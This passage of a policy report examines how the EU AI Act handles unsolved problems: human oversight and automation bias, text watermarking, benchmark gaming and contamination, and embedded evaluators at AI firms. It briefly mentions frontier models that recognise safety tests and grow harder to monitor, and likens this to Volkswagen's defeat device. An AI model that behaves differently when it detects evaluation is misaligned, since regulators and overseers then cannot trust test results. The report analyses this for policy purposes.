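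By October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says that the office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. The office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The regulator is therefore asking about test awareness and related problems, but has not yet made them criteria.

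Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It's unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers dispute whether it covers accidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The answer may depend on which versions of the models the companies were testing and whether those were already on sale in the EU. The Commission declined to comment on this in September. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

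The code may help the Commission here. Its signatories, including both companies, agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. A voluntary code can't extend the Act, but a company that relies on the code to show compliance will find it awkward to argue that its tests fall outside the rules.

So far the Commission has acted on break-ins, which anyone can recognise as failures. It has not publicly ruled that a developer's evaluation was too weak or its threshold too high. Such a case would be harder to win, because the developer could reply that there is no agreed method for doing better.

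### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two developers gave outsiders unusually close access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

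Access of this kind helps with some of the measurement problems. An evaluator working inside the company can see how a model behaves when employees use it for real work, as well as in tests it may recognise. The evaluator can also check whether the developer's own testers made a serious attempt at elicitation.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence, though. A bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank can't choose another one or end the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and set the terms of access, much as the Gujarat factories chose their pollution auditors before the experiment. The code requires evaluators to be financially independent of the developer, but the developer still chooses them and has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

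### Judgement, or marking one's own work

Supporters of the code see its flexibility as a strength. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers the same week as the code, argues that it gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations worldwide. The code's signatories also recognise that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", a caveat missing from Article 55's reference to standardised protocols. The chairs asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

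Critics reply that developers are assessing their own compliance. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results and how much computing power companies use. Leading developers are pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. If they succeed, they could end up both writing and applying the missing protocols.

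The critics are right about who chooses the tests, the tiers and the evaluators. Their case is weaker on who reads the results, because the AI Office gets the full report, can demand more samples and can evaluate a model itself. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission said, before its powers began, that it would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed. How much of this the AI Office can do depends partly on staff. The chairs thought its safety unit should grow to 100 people and needed to recruit as the British institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring.

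More staff would make the checking more independent and would probably expose careless evaluations. But they would not settle where to set the tiers, and a model could recognise the AI Office's tests as easily as its developer's.

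## Human oversight and the marking of AI content

The AI Act relies on people to catch some of what tests miss. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Article 50(2) separately requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output. Neither safeguard is reliable yet, so the two duties can show whether the robustness requirement is unusual in depending on an open safety problem.

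### What Article 14 requires

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight should prevent or reduce risks, particularly those that "persist despite" the Act's other requirements. If the triage model satisfies Article 15 and still ranks the fourth hospital's patients badly, the nurses are supposed to notice. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the hospital to take, or both. Article 14's fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

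| What overseers must be able to do | What the triage company can supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Instructions and a monitoring screen | The company doesn't know every limit |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the training material | Nurses who know about the bias may still follow the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of each ranking | A wrong ranking can come with a convincing explanation |
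| Disregard or override the output | An override button | Nurses press it only if they suspect a mistake |
| Stop the system | A stop button | A plausible but wrong queue gives no reason to press it |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act requires the company to help nurses "remain aware" of this tendency, but not to show that they resist it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find this duty hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a nurse with forty people waiting has less time to question a ranking than one with four, and the company doesn't control the queue or the staffing.

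Compliance with the last paragraph of Article 14 is easier to check. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, at least two competent people must separately verify it. An authority can confirm that two people did this, although both may have trusted the system too much. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

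The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty on staff training. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to support the development of that knowledge, and added that companies need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual.

Standards may eventually add more detail. Portail Qualité lists the European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, and an unfinished international one, ISO/IEC 42105, but doesn't describe what either would require. The international one has "guidance" in its title, so it will probably recommend measures rather than require them. Neither title suggests a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still difficult to define when oversight is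 effective, or when overseers have recognised their own automation bias, so such a figure would be hard to set.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such policies assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. They often can't, so requiring oversight often does little to prevent harm. The requirement can also make matters worse, because officials who would otherwise hesitate to adopt a flawed algorithm can point to the person overseeing it. Green says this creates a "false sense of security" and lets agencies avoid accountability.

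The loophole is narrower in the AI Act because Article 14 adds to the robustness duty rather than replacing it. However, Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, so the triage company could argue that a lower level is appropriate because nurses will catch the remaining mistakes. It is therefore important to know how many they catch.

### How well people catch mistakes

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists categorized 50 mammograms by level of suspicion and were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

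| Radiologists' experience | Correct answers when the suggestion was right | Correct answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures also give a rough idea of whether oversight improved accuracy. Anyone who accepted every suggestion for the last 40 images would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time and inexperienced ones about 62%, because they also changed some correct suggestions.

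Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that overseers correct, and s the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Oversight makes the final decisions more accurate only when

e × c > (1 − e) × s

This holds for the very experienced radiologists once the system is wrong more than about 28% of the time, and for the inexperienced ones once it is wrong more than about 51% of the time. By this measure, more accurate systems therefore need more skilled overseers. But the measure treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a hospital might reasonably accept moving several patients up the queue needlessly to save one with a heart attack. Dratsch and colleagues also chose the system's error rate, so the results don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

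Training didn't prevent automation bias in the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

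The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and flawed advice lowered the score by 14 percentage points, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The share of correct top diagnoses was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. AI-Rx therefore goes too far in concluding that education can't solve the problem.

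Overseers can also fail by overriding the AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the study, says participants largely ignored the AI, in line with their own prejudices, for example about nationality. A warning about automation bias wouldn't help here, because these overseers weren't relying too much on the AI.

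Oversight helped in a 2022 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. Twenty-one endoscopists judged 504 videos of growths found during colonoscopies, with and without advice from an AI. They followed the advice more when it was correct (an odds ratio of 3.48) than when it was wrong (1.85), and endoscopists and AI together outperformed either alone. The endoscopists weighed their own confidence against the AI's reliability in each case, which they could do because they often had good grounds for their own judgement.

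The information overseers receive may also matter. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment where people made parole decisions with AI recommendations. But The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

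Green's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it applies to many of the situations that Article 14 covers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. However, the mammogram and ChatGPT experiments show that expertise does not always prevent automation bias.

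Unlike an automated check, the nurses at the fourth hospital know that they write "CP" for chronic pain, so they may well notice when the model sends such a patient to the front of the queue. They are less likely to notice an 85-year-old near the back whose only symptom is confusion, because nothing about that ranking looks odd. The triage company could test this by giving nurses a simulated queue with known mistakes and counting how many they correct, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require it to.

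### Article 50(2) and a watermark in words

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The feasibility limit appears only in the second requirement. Read literally, a provider must always mark its output, and only the quality of the mark depends on what is feasible.

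The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so it now applies to both.

Plain text copied from a chatbot can't carry a signed label as an image file can, so a watermark in text has to be in the choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens (words or pieces of words) are on a "green" list at each step, and the model slightly favours those tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

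Let T be the number of tokens in a text, G the number that are green, and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list. A person who knows nothing of the lists will pick a green token with probability γ, so the expected count is γT. The test statistic measures how far the actual count exceeds it, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 5.7. If tokens in unmarked text are independent, fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high.

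Watermarks are harder to detect in short or predictable texts. With the same 70% share of green tokens, a text of 50 tokens gives a z-score of only 2.8. A factual answer leaves the model fewer words to choose from, so its green share might be 60%, and a 200-token answer would then also give a z-score of 2.8.

Someone also has to choose the score at which a text counts as marked. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 30,000. That may be acceptable to a teacher with 300 essays, but a platform that checks 100 million posts a day would wrongly flag more than 3,000 of them. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but miss more marked text. The formula gives the error rate for each threshold, but it can't determine which rate society should accept.

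### What survives ordinary editing

Even an untouched passage can become hard to detect when it is part of a longer text. If a journalist places the 200 marked tokens in an article with 600 of her own, about 440 of the 800 will be green. The z for the whole article is 2.8, below the threshold. A detector that also examines shorter stretches could find the passage, but running so many tests would require a stricter threshold.

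Rewriting weakens the signal further. In a 2023 follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to rewrite marked text thoroughly. The watermark was still detectable, but detection took 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. According to Google's documentation for its text watermark, SynthID Text, the mark withstands cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but the detector's confidence drops sharply after a thorough rewrite or a translation.

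Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), whose signatories acknowledge that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. According to the code, a detector may give "misleading or low-confidence results" for plain text, and forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in unmarked content, are not yet mature enough to satisfy the law.

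### The code on marking

The code turns Article 50(2) into specific duties. Providers must generally mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. Providers must offer a detector, usually for free, but may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and authorities.

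According to the code, the 200-token limit reflects what current methods can do and is expected to fall as they improve. This is an unusually open way to write an unsolved problem into a requirement, because anyone can see which texts are exempt and why.

The code is less definite about how well the marks must work. Providers must measure how often their detector errs, using varied samples that, where possible, were not used to develop the system. They must repeat the measurements after common changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots and paraphrasing, and also assess deliberate attacks. They must demonstrate "low error rates", but the code sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own benchmarks.

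A provider could therefore report that its detector finds 99% of marked texts before editing and 60% after paraphrasing. An authority would have to decide whether 60% is the best that is technically feasible. As with the draft ISO/IEC standard on robustness, the provider runs a real test and sets its own pass mark, but here the authority can review the result.

The Commission judged the code adequate on 9 July 2026, according to the European Outdoor Group's *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*. Signing is voluntary and creates no presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, providers that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities will assess them individually.

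By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for the section on providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Meta, which did not sign the code on general-purpose models. Amazon and xAI are not on the list.

### What a firm has to prove

The triage company can show that it complies with Article 14 by producing instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working override button. If nurses then follow a bad ranking, an authority could argue that oversight was not "effective", but it would have no agreed measure of effectiveness. The company could answer that it had enabled the nurses to do everything Article 14 lists.

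Under Article 50(2), a chatbot provider has to produce error rates. An authority can check them by taking a thousand of the chatbot's answers, editing them in ordinary ways and running the provider's detector on them. If the provider says nothing better was feasible, the authority can compare the provider's results with a rival's. The provider can rely on the words "as far as this is technically feasible" to excuse a weak mark only while nobody else does much better at a reasonable cost.

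The wording of the two articles explains only part of this difference. Article 14 also contains qualifying language, and Article 8 ties it to the state of the art just as Article 50(2) ties marking. The more important reason is that a watermark comes with a way to measure it and the provider controls both the mark and the detector, while oversight depends on nurses whom the provider may never meet. Adding "as far as technically feasible" to Article 14 would give the company another excuse without giving the authority a way to measure oversight.

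The limit in Article 50(2) also has a drawback for the public. A provider can comply even if its mark disappears when someone translates a text, so a reader can't conclude from a missing mark that a person wrote it. Under the code, marking is effective when people can access and understand the detector's results, but the code sets "no quantitative evaluation metric" for this and makes studies of whether people understand the results optional.

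## How firms and researchers respond

Once a company's ability to sell its product depends on a test result, the company has a reason to raise that result as cheaply as possible. Some ways of doing this improve the product, but others raise only the result, and not always through cheating.

### Picking the best of twenty versions

Suppose the triage company trains twenty versions of its model, each correct for 90% of patients, and tests every version on a different random set of 400 patients. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of twenty such scores averages about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the company should expect its highest score to be about 92.8%. If it reports that figure, it overstates the model's accuracy by almost three percentage points, even though it ran every test properly.

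The effect on the chance of passing is larger. If the pass mark is 92%, a single version has about a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is nearly 90%. Testing all the versions on the same 400 patients reduces the problem, because similar models tend to err on the same people. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected best score drops to about 91.4%. Testing the highest-scoring version once more on 400 new patients solves the problem, as long as the company doesn't pick another version if the result is disappointing.

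This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975.

The problem is more serious when the metric itself rewards the wrong thing. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated the score of a program that always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real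 models they tested. A rule that counted only dangerous misses would have the same weakness, because a triage model could avoid them all by calling every patient urgent.

A developer who can choose the benchmark has even more freedom to present a model favourably. Among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and the worst score for recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Neither result is wrong, because the two benchmarks measure different behaviour. But a small model may do well on AgentHarm partly because it is too weak to finish the task, and its developer could truthfully advertise the best AgentHarm score of the 18.

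### A fee for taking the test

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a regulator can keep failing models off the market without also keeping out good ones. The regulator sees each model's behavior only on a limited sample, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. In their scheme, the provider pays an entry fee, and the test result determines how much it may earn, up to a cap. If the fee is €1 million and the cap is €20 million, the regulator needs a test that a failing model passes at most 5% of the time. The provider of such a model can expect to earn at most €1 million, which is no more than the fee, so it has no reason to enter.

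This works against the twenty versions only if the company pays for every attempt. If it paid one fee for twenty independent attempts, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least once and could expect up to €12.8 million.

The scheme also relies on providers knowing whether their models comply. The triage company doesn't know this for the fourth hospital, and a fee would not deter it from selling a model it wrongly believes is good.

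Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can work perfectly only if the set of failing result distributions is closed (a technical condition) and mixing failing models at random always produces another failure. Many plausible rules don't meet the second condition. Suppose a rule requires more than 80% accuracy for men and for women. One model reaches 95% for men and 70% for women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each patient to one of the two models with equal probability reaches 82.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model. Whether that is evasion depends on the purpose of the rule. Neither group is now badly served on average, but the quality of each patient's ranking depends on chance. Checklists with several criteria often have this weakness, even when each criterion would be enforceable on its own.

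### Policies that courts accept as compliance

Companies can also respond to a vague duty by creating policies, procedures and job titles. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers did this after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much of its practical meaning open. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that managers filled the gap with antidiscrimination policies and grievance procedures, and that courts came to treat these as signs of compliance. She calls this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations the law regulates help decide what it means. Almost every American company now has such policies, but Edelman points out that women and minorities remain underrepresented, particularly in senior jobs.

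Edelman, Krieger and colleagues traced this process through court opinions in *When organizations rule* (2011). In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed who won in a representative sample of federal opinions from the Act's first 35 years. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of such structures without examining them. The two studies use the same data, so the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. A judge who has already decided for the employer may also mention its grievance procedure as a supporting reason, so the correlation doesn't show how often the procedure affected the outcome.

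Kimberly Krawiec's review of *Working Law* identifies three causes of symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. All three are present in the AI Act's robustness duty. The Act's presumption of conformity even writes deference to standards into law, but only to those the Commission has checked, whereas American employers designed their own grievance procedures.

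### What AI companies do first

Studies of AI companies are small, but they show both paperwork and real improvement. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a startup of about ten developers and related staff as it prepared for the AI Act. Its products weren't high-risk, and Jarvers was also its AI governance officer. In a 90-minute workshop in November 2025, eight employees turned 14 of the Act's requirements into tasks. For robustness, they listed documenting the company's existing measures first and stress testing later.

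Starting with documentation is reasonable, since a team has to know what it has before improving it. The employees found their work on performance, including robustness, valuable but laborious. They valued technical documentation and formal risk management much less, and saw them as serving auditors. Logging went best because the developers already wanted to trace the errors that customers reported, and one system served both that purpose and compliance. Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources.

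The startup already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that developers with such a certificate may still not know what the law requires of their product.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies. These employees had much more control over measuring problems than over getting them fixed. One joined a project three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

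Regulation gave these employees some leverage. Product teams were more willing to act when the ethics staff could present a problem as one of compliance or product quality, and other problems rarely got attention. A robustness duty could therefore help an engineer at the triage company who wants to test the model at a fourth hospital. But if the standard requires only a test report, the duty stops helping the engineer once the company has a report from the first three.

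A company may also try to escape the duty altogether. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law, and says it can be expected around the scope of the AI Act. For example, the triage company might describe its ranking as a scheduling aid to stay outside the Act, much as New York employers could decide that Local Law 144 didn't cover their hiring tools.

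### A coding test that wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and it solves the task if its fix passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks. It became a standard way to compare new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, flaws in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Every frontier model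 that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the official solution or details of the description for some tasks, which means it had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best models already scored 80.9%.

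Suppose a 2025 law had let hospitals use AI agents to change their software only if the agents scored at least 80% on this test. Because the test is too hard, a good agent might now fail if its developer had carefully removed the solutions from its training data, while a careless developer's agent passed. If the law had instead required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 85%, a model that had never seen the solutions could hardly have scored high enough to trigger them, however capable or dangerous it was.

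OpenAI could drop the test as soon as it lost confidence in the results. If the test had been written into law, a legislature would have had to amend the law, and companies that had already passed might have objected. A law can avoid this delay by referring to whatever test a named body currently recommends, as Texas does with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Here that would not have helped for long. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in February and withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new test's 731 public tasks are broken. Some checks were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. Frontier models' success rate on the test had risen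 from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI used AI agents to find many of these faults and says that benchmarks are becoming easier to check as models improve. This helps the people who maintain a test, but not a regulator whose rule still refers to the old version.

### What researchers choose to work on

If laws and buyers reward high scores on safety benchmarks, researchers and developers may prefer benchmarks where progress is easy. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how far such scores reflect general ability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading tests. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed. For image models, they used accuracy on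 ordinary ImageNet photographs as the capability score.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises naturally difficult photographs | 0.98 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.66 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 0.29 |
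| GCG | Resists computer-generated attack prompts | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. With so few models, correlations near 0.3 could be due to chance, though not those above 0.8. Among the robustness benchmarks, scores on harder photographs and altered text mostly reflect general capability, but resistance to deliberate attacks does not improve with scale. The unaltered tasks behind AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.62, so adding typos and paraphrases barely changed which models did well.

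A benchmark can be useful even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models really cope better with unfamiliar photographs, hospitals benefit whatever the reason. "Safetywashing" means presenting ordinary growth in capability as progress on safety. A company facing a robustness rule could do this by training a bigger model and reporting its ImageNet-A score. On the benchmarks at the other end of the table, more capable models do worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

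These correlations come from models that are now more than two years old. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the correlation can depend on the metric even within one benchmark. On R-Judge, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.76 for F1 but 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless. A regulator who chooses between these metrics therefore also decides, perhaps without knowing it, whether a generally better model is enough to pass. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they extended the comparison to 18 models.

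There is much less evidence that laws have changed what researchers study. Ren and colleagues say that regulatory scrutiny and the search for grants both encourage safetywashing, but offer no data on either. The AI Act has clearly prompted some work, such as software that checks compliance with Article 15, but this may have added to research on robustness rather than displaced it.

### The catalytic converter

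A demanding requirement can also push firms to develop the technology needed to meet it. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. No mass-produced car could meet this standard, and the manufacturers said they couldn't meet the deadline. The penalty was up to $10,000 per car. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a one-year delay in 1973, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which turns these gases into less harmful ones. By the early 1980s new cars generally met the original limits for both pollutants, although Congress had by then relaxed its limit for nitrogen oxides.

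Carmakers had moved slowly when they had no such duty. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. Defenders of the AI Act can argue that AI suppliers will likewise put serious money into robustness only when they have to.

However, the car problem was open in only one of the four ways that matter here. Engineers had a definition, grams of pollutant per mile, and a measurement, which they made by running the car on rollers through a fixed driving cycle and collecting the exhaust. Congress had set the threshold, which was partly a political choice, but everyone could tell whether a car met it. Only a practical method was missing. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, so the law pushed companies to make a known idea cheap and durable. Lead ruins the catalyst, so petrol stations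 also had to start selling unleaded fuel, which the car companies didn't control.

No comparable idea exists for hospitals outside the training data. A limit on the miss rate at each customer's hospital might still push suppliers to make local tuning cheap. A duty to be "as resilient as possible" gives them less reason to do so, because they can meet it without knowing the miss rate.

Volkswagen later showed that a measurable outcome is not enough if companies know where the measurement takes place. It sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Frontier models raise a similar difficulty when they pick up signs of a safety test, which they can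 do without being programmed to.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and the EPA made the case public in September 2015. The researchers could run this test because nitrogen oxides can be measured in the same units on a motorway as in a laboratory, and because anyone can buy or borrow a car. An outsider who suspected the triage model would need patient records from the fourth hospital and doctors willing to judge which cases had been urgent.

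The 1970 limits therefore probably succeeded largely because the outcome could be measured, though the fines and the firm deadline also mattered. Among the duties in the AI Act, marking AI-generated content is closest to the car case, because an authority can test the marks itself. Measuring the miss rate at a hospital comes next, since it requires labelled cases. Assessing loss of human control, which the EU code requires of developers, is much further from the car case, because nobody can yet say what quantity a test would measure.

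## Ways to write requirements while a problem is unsolved

Congress could set a hard limit on car emissions in 1970 because engineers could already measure exhaust. Drafters who lack a measurement or a method can still write useful requirements. Regulators and researchers have developed at least six ways to do so, which address different gaps.

| Design | Definition | Measurement | Method | Threshold |
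|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared operating conditions | Names the conditions | Limits testing to them | No help | No help |
| Statement of what is untested | Names the conditions | Shows where it is missing | No help | No help |
| Monitoring with triggers | No help | Takes place at the site | Permits planned repairs | Someone must fix it in advance |
| Assurance case | Makes the claim explicit | Shows where it is missing | No help | The provider must defend it |
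| Sector thresholds and a repository | Set for each sector | Common tests | Lists the best available | Set for each sector |
| Withholding approval | No help | No help | Waits for one | No help |

### Declared operating conditions

A provider can limit its promise to conditions it names. Aviation engineers call these conditions the operational domain, or the operational design domain when they apply to the component that contains the machine-learning model. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give examples such as an altitude range, lighting, rain, fog and a restriction to flights between 10 am and 2 pm. They also call for checking during operation that conditions match the training data.

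The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds its guidance on machine learning around such declarations. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wants evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where the domain ends and what the system should not be used for. EASA is still developing the guidance. It proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act in November 2025, and put a new issue of its AI concept paper out for comment in June 2026.

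A promise limited to a narrow domain is worth little unless the tests cover that domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines require proof that testing has left no critical gaps in the domain. That can take a very large number of tests. If the triage company describes its domain by ten features, such as age, pulse and record system, and divides each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Its 3,000 test cases can cover at most 0.03% of them. Covering every pair of ranges is much easier, because there are only 1,125 pairs and each patient covers 45. But such tests could miss a fault that appears only when a patient is very old, is confused and has a normal pulse.

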